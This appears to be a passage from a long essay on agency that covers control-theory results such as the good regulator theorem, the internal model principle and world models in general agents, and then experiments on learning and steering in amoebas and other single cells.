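I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the reading. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives a second proof in a few steps. Once the controller has its reading, the remaining uncertainty about the state is H(X|C). The controller gets no further information, so from there it can remove no more uncertainty than a controller without a sensor could. An onlooker who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does. The uncertainty at the start was H(X), and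 H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information, so the sensor increases the most uncertainty a controller can remove by at most I(X; C).

For example, a room is equally likely to be hot or cold, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the goal is a hot room. A controller can "swap", which makes a hot room cold or a cold room hot, or "leave", which does nothing. Without a thermometer, the controller can't remove any of the uncertainty, because the room has a 50% chance of being hot after either action.

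Now suppose the controller has a thermometer that is wrong 10% of the time, and swaps whenever the reading is "cold". The room ends up hot whenever the reading was right, which is 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The controller has removed 0.53 bits. The mutual information between the room and the reading is also 0.53 bits, so no other way of using this thermometer could remove more. The calculation is the same for a thermometer made of mercury, silicon or protein.

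The two actions are artificial. A real heater can make a room hot whether it started hot or cold, and a controller with that action could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without a thermometer. The first term of the limit allows for this. Sensing matters when no single action suits every case, as with the timer in the heating example.

A controller can also waste information. If the room is already hot 90% of the time, the same thermometer provides about 0.21 bits, but swapping whenever it reads "cold" still leaves the room hot 90% of the time. When the reading is "cold", the room is equally likely to be hot or cold, so a swap is as likely to cool the room as to heat it.

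Less uncertainty doesn't always mean better control, either. A thermometer that is *always* wrong provides a full bit of information, because anyone who knows this can reverse the reading. A controller that keeps the old rule will make the room cold every time, which removes all the uncertainty but never reaches the goal. Touchette and Lloyd say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

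Their mathematics also shows how strongly a controller should react. Suppose the room's deviations from its target follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and so do the thermometer's errors. If the controller corrects by the whole measured deviation, it replaces the room's deviation with the thermometer's error, so the room varies as much as before. If it corrects by half, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 degrees. That removes half a bit, which is exactly the limit. In general, the best fraction to correct by is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the room's temperature and N is the variance of the thermometer's errors. A controller that makes a single correction from a noisy reading should therefore react more weakly the noisier its sensor is, whatever the two are made of.

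Some systems become harder to predict no matter what the controller does. If uncertainty doubles at every step under every available action, the sensor has to provide at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

The commenter's research programme on thermometers could therefore measure how many bits a reading provides about the temperature. But a thermometer that isn't connected to a controller provides the same number of bits and removes none of the uncertainty about the room. The programme would study measurement, which agency needs, rather than a thermometer's own agency.

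### Does a good regulator have to be a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but what they proved is narrower than the title. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that, among regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, this means that each state of the system has one fixed response, so the regulator behaves like a copy of the system that may treat several of its states as one.

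The theorem covers only the simplest good regulators. Suppose a house has two identical heaters, and on cold days its regulator tosses a coin to decide which to use. It keeps the house at 20 °C as well as any other regulator, but the weather doesn't determine its response, so it isn't an image of the weather. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, therefore point out that the theorem applies to only some good regulators, although its title refers to every good regulator.

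The "model" can also be empty. If one response suits every kind of weather, the simplest regulator always gives that response, and a constant response still counts as an image of the system, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is therefore right not to accept a fixed rule from states to actions as meaningful evidence of a model.

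### The thermostat's model, or its engineers'

The theorem also came up in the 2022 exchange. One participant cited it to support the idea that amoebas and humans both need an internal model of their surroundings, and suggested that an amoeba's might be in its gene regulation. Another had never managed to match the theorem's terms to any real control system, and thought it obvious that a room thermostat contains no model of anything.

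The first participant replied that the model is implicit in the structure of the whole system. The thermostat switches the heater on when the room is too cold, which implies that heaters make rooms warmer. Engineers did the modelling beforehand and built the results into the device, much as evolution built information about the surroundings into the amoeba's genes. The critic agreed that the engineers have a model, because one can get their knowledge out of them by asking questions, but said that the thermostat only compares two temperatures and works a switch. Nobody who opened it would find a prediction or an expectation in it. The critic added that some controllers do contain models, and that one can find out which by looking at how they work.

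A thermostat's switching rule carries information, since somebody who dug up the device could infer that it had worked a heater and not a cooler. But an internal model is a part of a system whose *states* correspond to states of the surroundings and can be used to predict them. The thermostat has no state that corresponds to what its heater does. Its rule stays the same when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, which is why its agency is only inherited, in the sense used earlier. The metal strip's states correspond to the present temperature, but the device doesn't use them to predict the next one.

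### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more precise result in 1976, the internal model principle. It applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. If a controller receives only the error, eventually cancels a certain type of disturbance exactly, and still does so after small changes to the system, then it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

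Suppose the temperature outside the heated room swings between 0 °C and 10 °C every 24 hours. To hold the room at exactly 20 °C, the heater's power has to swing between 67% and 33% of its maximum. But while the room stays at 20 °C, the error is zero, so the controller receives no sign of whether it is day or night. It can produce the right swing only if some part of it oscillates with a 24-hour period without any input.

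For a constant disturbance, the controller only needs a part that keeps its value while the error is zero. The store in integral feedback does this, so it counts as a very simple internal model. It represents the disturbance as unchanging over time and contains nothing about walls, clouds or food.

The principle doesn't apply to an on/off thermostat, because the thermostat never holds the room at exactly 20 °C. It switches when the temperature has drifted half a degree in either direction, and because it tolerates this error, it doesn't need a model of the day. A controller with an outdoor thermometer could also do without the oscillating part, since it would receive the outdoor temperature as well as the error.

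### Beliefs for any good regulator

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, but they define "model" differently. In their framework, an agent's internal state determines its action, and the reading it then receives helps determine its next state. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there are starting points from which the agent and environment stay in the good set forever.

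A simple thermostat fits this description. At each step, the room warms by 1 °C if the heater is on and cools by 1 °C if it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The good set is every temperature from 19 °C to 21 °C. Starting at 19 °C with the heater on, the room goes through 20, 21, 20 and 19 °C, and then repeats.

In this cycle, the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C whenever the thermostat is on, and at 20 °C or 21 °C whenever it is off. The observer can treat these temperatures as what the thermostat believes in each state. The beliefs also change sensibly. When the thermostat is on, it believes the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C and heats it, so the next temperature should be 20 °C or 21 °C. If the reading is 21 °C, the thermostat switches off and believes the room is at 20 °C or 21 °C. A person with the same evidence would know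 it was 21 °C, but the definition allows an agent to forget details.

The theorem generalises this. An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently and that always imply its goal is being met. McCarthy's thermostat turned on the heat because it believed the room was too cold, but under the theorem's interpretation a working thermostat never believes this. Two reasonable observers can therefore attribute quite different beliefs to the same device, which supports Virgo and colleagues' claim that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. They add that the choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

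Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "beliefs" can never change, however complicated the door's surroundings are. A detective who follows up clues and rules out suspects is at the other extreme. The model attributed to the detective should reflect what the detective knows, because the detective's state and that of the case keep affecting each other.

By this definition, a thermometer can be a good regulator. Suppose a room's temperature follows a fixed daily course, and a very fast thermometer always shows it correctly. If the observer's good set is "the reading matches the room", the room and thermometer always stay in that set, and the thermometer "believes" that the room is at the temperature shown. Its beliefs change all day, so it does better than the doorstop, but it doesn't steer anything. The definition allows this because the good set may include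 the agent's own states, and the agent doesn't have to affect anything outside itself. This may be a good definition of staying within limits, but agency requires more than that.

Virgo and colleagues don't share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone who wants to design a regulator should begin by building a model, since the model may be as empty as the doorstop's. They suggest that the observer's freedom could be reduced by defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. This would connect their theorem with the arguments about self-maintenance.

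### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask when an agent's choices are enough to infer how its environment works, not just whether they allow a possible interpretation. They consider an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state completely and doesn't act at random. It is given goals, which may be long sequences of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to a given length, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible agent's.

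The icy floor from the mouse example illustrates the method. Suppose a robot on that floor goes where it meant to go on 75% of its moves. Someone offers it two goals for a run of 100 moves: that at most k succeed, or that more than k succeed. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot picks "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 90. As k rises, a perfect robot changes its choice at 75, so an observer could work out how slippery the ice is from the robot's choices alone.

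Let p be the true probability of some transition, n the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of p is then at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.065. Sequences a hundred times longer would reduce it to about 0.0065. In this setting, the behaviour of anything that succeeds at long and varied tasks must contain an accurate model of the environment, even if nobody put one there.

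The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat because the thermostat has only one kind of goal. A user can change its set point, but can't instruct it to warm the room twice before midnight or to choose the easier of two sequences. We can infer from its behaviour that its designers expected heat when the contact closed, but not how much they expected. The same switching rule worked at 5 °C and at 0 °C outdoors, although the heater warmed the room at different speeds.

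Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate results without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. It only has to pick the action most likely to succeed at the next step, and the same agent may do this correctly in many different environments.

In an experiment, researchers trained agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. The result concerns what an agent's behaviour contains, and doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a richer sense.

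Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, allowing the agent to act at random and see only part of its environment. For agents that act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best possible choice, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the ice.

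### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most general proposal of this kind. It starts from the fact that anything that goes on existing stays within a limited range of states. An observer can describe such a system as if it had a model of which sensory states to expect, and as if it acted to avoid surprising ones. The surprise of a sensory state is minus the logarithm of its probability under the model. Free energy is a quantity that can never be smaller than the surprise:

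free energy = surprise + mismatch between the system's estimate of the causes and the best estimate

A system can reduce free energy by improving its estimate, which reduces the mismatch, or by acting so that its sensory states become less surprising. When this account is applied to a thermostat, the set point becomes an expectation. If the model gives readings near 20 °C a probability of 0.9 and all others together 0.1, a cold room has a surprise of 3.3 bits and a room near 20 °C only 0.15. The heater reduces surprise by bringing the room to the expected temperature. The difference in direction of fit between a reading and a set point then becomes a difference in whether the system removes a mismatch by revising its estimate or by acting.

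One participant in the 2022 exchange recommended the principle because it covers everything from amoebas to humans. The contributor who started the discussion replied that it seemed to describe any control system that minimises prediction error, so a walking robot would count as alive. The participant agreed that the principle covers robots, but said that being alive also requires finding material and energy for one's own repair. The participant saw the principle more as a way to organise the study of a system than as an explanation.

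In another online discussion, a critic asked for an example of something that maintains itself, and so falls under the principle, but is not an "active inference agent", the theory's name for a system that acts on its expectations. The critic would have suggested a room with a mechanical thermostat and a space heater, but a defender had already classified the heated room as one.

The loop that steers the temperature runs through the heated room, so counting the room as an agent isn't absurd. But a description that fits everything that persists can't explain how agents differ from other things that persist. Conservation of energy also applies to everything, but it rules out particular events, such as a heater that runs forever without fuel. The free energy principle becomes similarly testable only when someone specifies a system's model and uses it to predict the system's behaviour, and then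 most of the explanation comes from that specific model. Virgo and colleagues' work grew partly out of an attempt to remove technical assumptions from one version of the principle, but they don't know whether their theorem has any precise relation to it.

### One theory or shared constraints

*We are confused about agency* compares agents with living things, which share some principles and limits but no single mechanism. A critic in the comments thought the present theory, in which an ideal agent maximises expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one remains to be found. The critic pointed out that physicists before Einstein could also have been told they weren't confused, because their equations for space and time made accurate predictions. The writer replied that Einstein replaced one elegant theory with another, and that little progress outside physics looks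 like this. Different theories may suit different aspects of agency. The writer added that agents invent theories, so a theory of agents has to cover more and more material, and it is hard to say where its core ends.

Another critic proposed identifying the core as whatever minds converge on over time, whatever determines their ultimate effects, and whatever they keep when they can modify themselves. The writer doubted that there is a clean answer to what determines a mind's ultimate effects, just as there is no short answer to what determines how an embryo or an ecosystem develops.

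The results for controllers fit the writer's picture fairly well. Ashby's law and the limit on sensing rule out some achievements without describing how any agent works, much as thermodynamics does for living things. The internal model principle and the theorem about general agents go further and specify something that a successful system must contain. But these two results start from different assumptions, and "model" means an oscillating part in the first and a set of probabilities that an outsider can recover in the second. A unified theory would have to explain why both kinds of model are needed, and where the second becomes unavoidable between a thermostat and a robot that takes instructions.

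## What amoebas and other single cells can do

An amoeba falls somewhere between a thermostat and a robot that takes instructions, and biologists have tried for more than a century to find out where. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described an amoeba that seemed to hunt. He had tried to cut a smaller amoeba in two with a glass rod, which left its rear part trailing as a ball on a thin thread. A larger amoeba bumped into the ball, turned, followed it and began to swallow it. When the smaller amoeba changed course, so did the larger one. The thread broke, and the larger amoeba moved off with the ball inside it. Then the ball put out pseudopods, the temporary bulges with which amoebas crawl, and escaped. The larger amoeba reversed, caught up with it and swallowed it again. Some minutes later the ball escaped again, and the larger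 amoeba did not turn back.

In his best-known remark, Jennings wrote that if an amoeba were as large as the animals people meet every day, people would attribute pleasure, pain, hunger and desire to it on the same basis as they do to a dog (quoted in Money, 2026, *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*).

That is a claim about what people would say, and the chase can't show whether they would be right, since a homing torpedo also turns when its target turns. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes the rival view of the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained such behaviour by tropisms, which are unlearned movements toward or away from light, chemicals or electric current. Jennings thought that single cells could also learn. When he kept disturbing *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell, it bent away, then changed the beat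 of its hairs, then contracted, and finally let go of its anchor. Most experts stopped believing this result after a later attempt to repeat it failed, but that attempt had used a different species of *Stentor*. An experiment with the right species confirmed his account in 2019.

### How an amoeba finds its direction

Biologists understand steering best in *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba one or two hundredths of a millimetre long. When food runs out, these cells release a chemical called cyclic AMP (cAMP) and crawl toward higher concentrations of it until as many as 100,000 of them have gathered in one place. *E. coli* has to swim and compare concentrations over time, but a *Dictyostelium* cell can compare the concentrations at its two ends, and it can steer even when they differ by only about 2%.

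Suppose the cell has 80,000 receptors for cAMP, and half of them are occupied. If the cAMP concentration differs by 2% across the cell, the front half has only about 100 more occupied receptors than the rear half, out of roughly 20,000 occupied in each. Molecules bind and leave at random, which alone would typically make the two halves differ by about 140. A single reading is therefore unreliable, and the cell has to average over time. Averaging ten independent readings would reduce the random difference to about 45.

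The standard model of what happens next is *local excitation, global inhibition*. Occupied receptors quickly produce an excitatory signal that stays near them. They also produce an inhibitory signal, more slowly, that spreads through the whole cell. Excitation at any point thus follows the concentration there, while inhibition follows the average over the cell. In the simplest version, the response depends on their ratio:

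response at a point = local concentration / average concentration

In the example, this ratio is 1.01 at the front and 0.99 at the rear. If someone suddenly doubles the concentration everywhere, excitation doubles before inhibition has changed. The ratio jumps to about 2 all round the cell, and the whole surface responds briefly. Inhibition then catches up, and the ratio returns to 1.01 and 0.99. Further reactions amplify this small difference until the cell builds protein filaments at the front, which push the membrane outward.

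A drug that breaks down these filaments stops the cell from crawling, but signalling molecules still gather on the side facing the source, so the cell can detect a direction without moving. The model doesn't account for the pseudopods that cells put out even where there is no cAMP. Later versions add a network that fires at random, and the gradient only makes it fire more often at the front.

Like a thermostat, the cell acts on the difference between a reading and a reference value. But the cell's inhibition adjusts to the surrounding concentration, whereas a thermostat's set point stays fixed. The cell can also move in any direction, while a thermostat can only switch on or off. None of this requires learning, and the mechanism would keep the cell moving toward higher cAMP even if that began to lead somewhere harmful.

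### Amoebas in an electric field

The best-known learning experiment on amoebas used *Amoeba proteus*, a much larger species. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) tried to condition it as Ivan Pavlov had conditioned dogs to salivate at a bell. They used an electric field instead of the bell and a peptide instead of food. The peptide is a small molecule that bacteria release, and it may signal to an amoeba that prey is near.

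With no electric field or peptide gradient, 50 amoebas wandered in all directions. In an electric field of about 300 millivolts per millimetre, nearly all of another 50 crawled to the negative pole, the cathode. With a peptide gradient and no field, 86% of a third group of 50 crawled toward the peptide.

The researchers then set the two stimuli against each other by putting the peptide at the positive pole, the anode. After half an hour, 53% of 180 amoebas had gone to the anode, 45% had gone to the cathode, and three had not moved. The researchers moved amoebas from the anode into plain liquid for five minutes, then placed them in a chamber that had never contained the peptide and switched on the field.

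| Earlier treatment | Amoebas tested in the field alone | Share that went to the anode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% |
| Peptide alone | 50 | 0% |
| Field alone | 25 | 0% |
| Both, and the amoeba went to the cathode | 25 | 0% |
| Both, and the amoeba went to the anode | 85 | 82% |
| The same, in a second test with the poles swapped | 50 | 58% |
| The same, with a half-hour rest before the second test | 25 | 56% |

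When the poles were swapped, more than half of the amoebas followed the anode to the other side, which showed that they were not just heading for a familiar place or keeping to their old direction. In those that lost the new behaviour during the tests, it had lasted 44 minutes on average, or about 3% of the life of a cell that divides about once a day.

The 82% covers only amoebas that had already gone to the anode, because no others took the test. It corresponds to about 43% of all the amoebas that experienced both stimuli together.

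The controls show that neither stimulus alone produces the change, but not that the amoebas connected the anode with food. De la Fuente and colleagues mention that the combination might simply make some cells reverse their usual direction in a field for about an hour. Putting the peptide at the cathode during the first stage could distinguish the two explanations. An amoeba that had learned where the food was would later go to the cathode, while one whose usual direction had been reversed would go to the anode. De la Fuente and colleagues say they can't claim Pavlovian conditioning in the strict sense until someone has run a complete set of controls.

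They found a similar but weaker effect in a related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*. Of 160 cells, 39% went to the anode with the peptide present, and 71% of those went to it again without the peptide. A follow-up from the same group, *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, reports conditioning in three species and covers more than 2,000 cells. The number of cells makes a fluke unlikely, but a replication by another laboratory would better guard against a flaw in the set-up.

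### Slowing down before the next shock

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that biologists also call an amoeba. It is an unusual one, a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several square metres. In an experiment published in 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to three spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals, and the moulds slowed down each time. The researchers then kept the air warm and moist, but many of the moulds still slowed down when the next spell would have been due.

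One explanation is that the cell contains many chemical oscillators with different periods. Regular shocks bring the oscillators with a matching period into step, and these stay in step for a while after the shocks stop. An electronic circuit with a memristor can imitate the behaviour, so anticipation of this kind does not require the cell to picture the future.

*Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 35% and 60% of the slime moulds slowed at the right time, depending on the interval. Only 10% slowed at three missed shocks in a row, and 40% never did.

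Mueller and colleagues looked for the same ability in *Amoeba proteus*, which moves less when blue light falls on it. They gave each of 21 amoebas four flashes of 10 or 20 seconds, separated by 60 to 100 seconds of darkness, and measured how fast the fluid streamed inside the cell. When the fifth flash was due but didn't come, the median speed fell by 30%, from 23 to 16 micrometres per second, and then rose again. At the second and third missed flashes, the group as a whole showed no significant drop.

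Mueller and colleagues also counted how many individual amoebas slowed down at each missed flash. An amoeba passed if its slowest three seconds or so during a missed flash were more than 20% below its typical speed just before. This criterion compares a minimum with a median, so ordinary fluctuations will often satisfy it. In the two stretches of recording made before any flash, five and eight of the 21 cells passed. At the first missed flash, 19 passed. Eight passed at both the first and the second, and six passed at all three, from which the researchers conclude that about a third of the cells kept the rhythm for several minutes. But eight cells at the second missed flash is no more than one would expect from amoebas that had never been exposed to the flashes.

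The result for the first missed flash is much stronger, though the people who measured the speeds knew which part of the recording they were looking at. Another limitation is that all 21 cells received regular flashes. A comparison group given irregular flashes would show whether the rhythm matters, or whether an amoeba slows down again some time after *any* series of flashes.

### Getting used to a bitter bridge

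Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Boisseau and colleagues (2016) studied it in the slime mould *Physarum*. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Once a day, each slime mould had to cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine, a bitter substance that slows *Physarum* down. The experiment had three groups, of 68, 82 and 100 slime moulds.

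Slime moulds that had to cross a bridge containing quinine day after day crossed it faster and faster. After two days of plain bridges, they were slow on quinine again. Their time on a plain bridge did not depend on how often they had encountered quinine, so they had not just become faster at crossing bridges in general.

*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, reports that slime moulds that were used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. This rules out simple fatigue and shows that they hadn't lost the ability to react to unpleasant chemicals. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* repeated the quinine experiment and again found habituation after four days. The behaviour changed when the experimenters disrupted the network of tubes through which the slime mould pumps its fluid, which suggests that part of the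 memory lies in the shape of the body.

Habituation is better established in single cells than conditioning, and a simple mechanism can produce it. In the model by Nishi and colleagues, the only quantities that change, apart from position, are the fluid pressures at the front and rear of the slime mould. The difference between these pressures drives the mould forward. Quinine alters the front pressure directly but the rear pressure only by diffusion, so each day's crossing starts from a state that earlier crossings have changed. The model reproduces all three findings with a typical error of just under an hour. Its equations never change, so a fixed rule with a slow memory is enough for this kind of learning.

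Similar behaviour doesn't always mean a similar mechanism. The ciliate *Stentor coeruleus*, a relative of the one Jennings watched, contracts when someone taps its dish but habituates, or stops contracting, after many taps. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) says it learns this with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But when the researchers blocked the production of new proteins, the cells habituated faster. The abstract of *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) says this is the opposite of what happens in animals.

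### Spaced pulses in human cells

People remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they cram. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, found a similar effect in two lines of human cells grown in dishes, one of them from kidney. They gave the cells a gene for luciferase, a light-producing enzyme, controlled by a genetic switch that matters for memory in neurons. Four short pulses of a chemical with gaps between them turned the gene on more strongly, and for longer, than the same dose in one long pulse. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells* adds that the long pulse caused weaker activation of several molecules involved in forming memories.

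The kidney cells show that a cell can have memory without agency. Each cell keeps a trace of how its stimuli were spaced, but it doesn't use the trace to reach or obtain anything, and the light it gives off is useful only to the experimenter. By contrast, a *Dictyostelium* cell crawling up a gradient steers well but remembers no more than the last few minutes. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation and the spacing effect, which is another reason not to treat either as a sign of agency.

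### The long dispute about conditioning

The claim that single cells can connect one stimulus with another is much older than the work on amoebas. In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of *Paramecium aurelia*, a swimming cell that feeds on bacteria. On every third training trial, she coated the wire with bacteria. Afterwards, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Cells exposed only to clean wires showed no such change. She later found that the response disappeared in the dark and that cells could retain it for up to 12 hours.

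Gelber's main critic, Donald Jensen, thought the training had changed the liquid and not the cells. If bacteria from the wire stayed behind in the middle of the dish, *Paramecia* would gather there whether or not they had learned anything. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the dish between trials, and Jensen replied that she hadn't stirred it enough. Two other researchers then repeated her experiment and stirred vigorously after the training. The response vanished, and they concluded that leftover bacteria had caused it.

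Gershman and colleagues think the objections of Gelber's critics were accepted too readily. They point out that stirring spreads the bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer marks where food is, and that animals also stop responding to a signal no longer connected with food. That is fair, but it means both sides predict the same result from stirring, so the experiment supports neither. It would be better to move the trained cells into fresh liquid before the test, as De la Fuente and colleagues did with their amoebas. Gershman and colleagues go further and call Gelber's evidence convincing, but the leftover bacteria seem too serious a problem for that.

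A 1979 experiment paired a vibration with an electric shock until *Paramecia* avoided the vibration. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the experiment did not rule out sensitisation, in which shocks make a cell more responsive to everything. But Gershman and colleagues say the experiment included a control group that received vibrations and shocks at random relative to each other and did not learn, which would be a good answer to the objection. Experiments with other unpleasant stimuli gave inconsistent results, and Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* calls the evidence for associative learning in cells highly suggestive but does not consider the question settled.

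Gershman's group has since run an experiment on *Stentor coeruleus*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports that the researchers gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, then less likely. A Russian report, Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, adds that the initial rise did not occur when the weak tap came alone. This comparison shows that the strong taps matter. Showing that their timing also matters would require a group that received just as many strong taps at unrelated moments. The work was still a preprint when both reports appeared.

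The same group has also reported a negative result in flatworms, which have brains and which textbooks have long treated as animals that can be conditioned. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) tried old and new methods of pairing light with shock, used software to judge the worms' movements, and found no evidence of learning. Since even a famous result in worms can fail to replicate, it is sensible to wait for independent replications in amoebas.

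### Learning what one's own movements do

Even successful conditioning would not show whether a cell passes the causal test, which requires it to change its behaviour when its *actions* have different effects. An amoeba could associate the anode with food without learning anything about its own crawling.

In early experiments, *Paramecia* in a narrow tube got better with practice at escaping by swimming down, as if they had learned which movement let them out. In 1994, Hinkle and Wood tried a similar task with *Stentor* and, in one version, put the way out at the top. The cells still swam down more and more often. This is very nearly the causal test, because the experimenters changed which movement led to escape and the cells didn't adjust their behaviour to match. Gershman and colleagues accept that the tube's orientation may explain the apparent learning.

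On a generous reading, the conditioned amoebas do better. The experimenters changed which direction led to the peptide, and many of the amoebas changed direction in later tests. If this result holds up, *Amoeba proteus* can adapt to at least one change in what its movements lead to, which puts it level with the thermostat that has a self-testing chip. One could test whether the amoeba's own movement plays a part by holding it still during exposure to the field and the peptide. If it later crawled to the anode anyway, it would not have learned from the results of crawling.

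No experiment described here shows an amoeba planning, that is, comparing possible actions before taking one. Psychologists have a simpler test of whether an animal acts on an expected outcome. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make the food unpleasant. If the rat presses less when it next sees the lever, it must be using what it knows about the outcome, since pressing has never produced anything bad. One could try this with a conditioned amoeba by making the peptide unpleasant and then switching on the field. Even if the amoeba passed, that would not show that it compares alternatives, and nothing in the experiments on rhythms or bridges suggests that it does.

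An amoeba doesn't need any of these abilities to meet the four-part definition of agency. The evidence that it adjusts its behaviour to a goal is chemotaxis, which nobody disputes, and this evidence doesn't depend on any of the claims about conditioning.

To call an amoeba's movement toward the peptide goal-directed, one has to know what food does for the cell as well as where the cell goes. *Amoeba proteus* crawls to the cathode even more reliably than to the peptide, but it is unclear what it gains there, and a long stay in the electric field makes it more likely to die. Loeb's word "tropism" suits the movement toward the cathode well.

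The philosophy thesis *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019) sets a somewhat higher standard for the most basic form of agency in living things. The organism must move toward the place that is best for it overall, given several features of its surroundings that may favor different directions. This excludes a thermostat, which responds only to temperature. Amoebas between a field and a peptide gradient faced this kind of situation, and they split almost evenly. Each cell may have weighed the two stimuli against each other, or it may have followed whichever one affected it more and ignored the other. Varying the strength of both stimuli and tracking individual cells would help decide between these explanations, and would not require the cells to learn anything.

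## Whether simple systems help to explain humans

As far as anyone has shown, an amoeba steers toward food without planning, whereas people plan, argue and change their minds. The participants in the 2022 LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether studying amoebas would teach them anything about people.

The contributor who started the discussion thought simple systems would help to explain humans, because the two differ only in degree. But a difference of degree doesn't guarantee that the smaller case explains the larger one. If each person with an infection passes it to 0.9 others on average, one case leads to about ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), and the outbreak ends. If each person passes it to 1.1 others, it can spread through a whole country. Epidemiologists can still learn about epidemics from small outbreaks, because they can measure this average in them and know what happens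 when it exceeds one. Nobody has a similar rule for agency that would let us predict something about a person from measurements of an amoeba.

Amoebas help to explain part of the human body, although the commenter who asked about the thermometer thought amoebas and humans are constructed too differently for this. Some white blood cells find bacteria by crawling up chemical gradients, much as the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* finds its neighbours. Both use receptors of the same family and filaments of the protein actin at the front of the cell. By studying amoebas, biologists have learned a good deal about how white blood cells in the human immune system find their direction, but this work doesn't explain how a person chooses a career.

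### Clay tokens and elevators

Another participant thought that an abstract thing may be easier to understand than its early forms. They compared the claim that nobody can understand human agency without understanding amoebas to the claim that nobody can understand digital addition without understanding Mesopotamian clay-token accounting. From about 8000 BC, people in the Near East kept accounts with small clay tokens whose shapes stood for different goods. Someone who can already add sees at once that combining two piles of oil tokens is addition, while someone who starts from the tokens has to discover that their number matters for addition and their shape doesn't.

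The contributor replied that we already understand addition but not agency, and that if all we had was a mysterious board with blinking lights, going back to clay tokens might not be a bad idea. This is fair, but as the objector pointed out, people can also discover addition by trying to count things. The objector added that amoebas are in some ways *less* simple as agents, just as a heavily optimised program is harder to follow than a plainly written one that does the same job.

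Multiplication by 10 shows how this happens. Software that translates a program for a processor may replace the multiplication with two shifts and an addition, because 10x = 8x + 2x. To multiply 7 (111 in binary) by 10, the processor adds 111000 (56) to 1110 (14). Someone who watched only the processor's registers, its small internal stores, would see 70 appear without any multiplication. Natural selection produces similarly obscure mechanisms. No molecule in *E. coli* stores the set point to which the cell's activity returns. Biologists could recognise integral feedback in the cell because engineers had already worked it out for machines.

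The objector also thought that humans are convenient to study because they sometimes write down the logical structures they use. The contributor distrusted people's inside view of their own minds, but anyone can check a written proof without relying on that view. The theory of computation began this way in 1936, when Alan Turing arrived at his abstract machine by asking what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, without needing to know anything about neurons or clay tokens.

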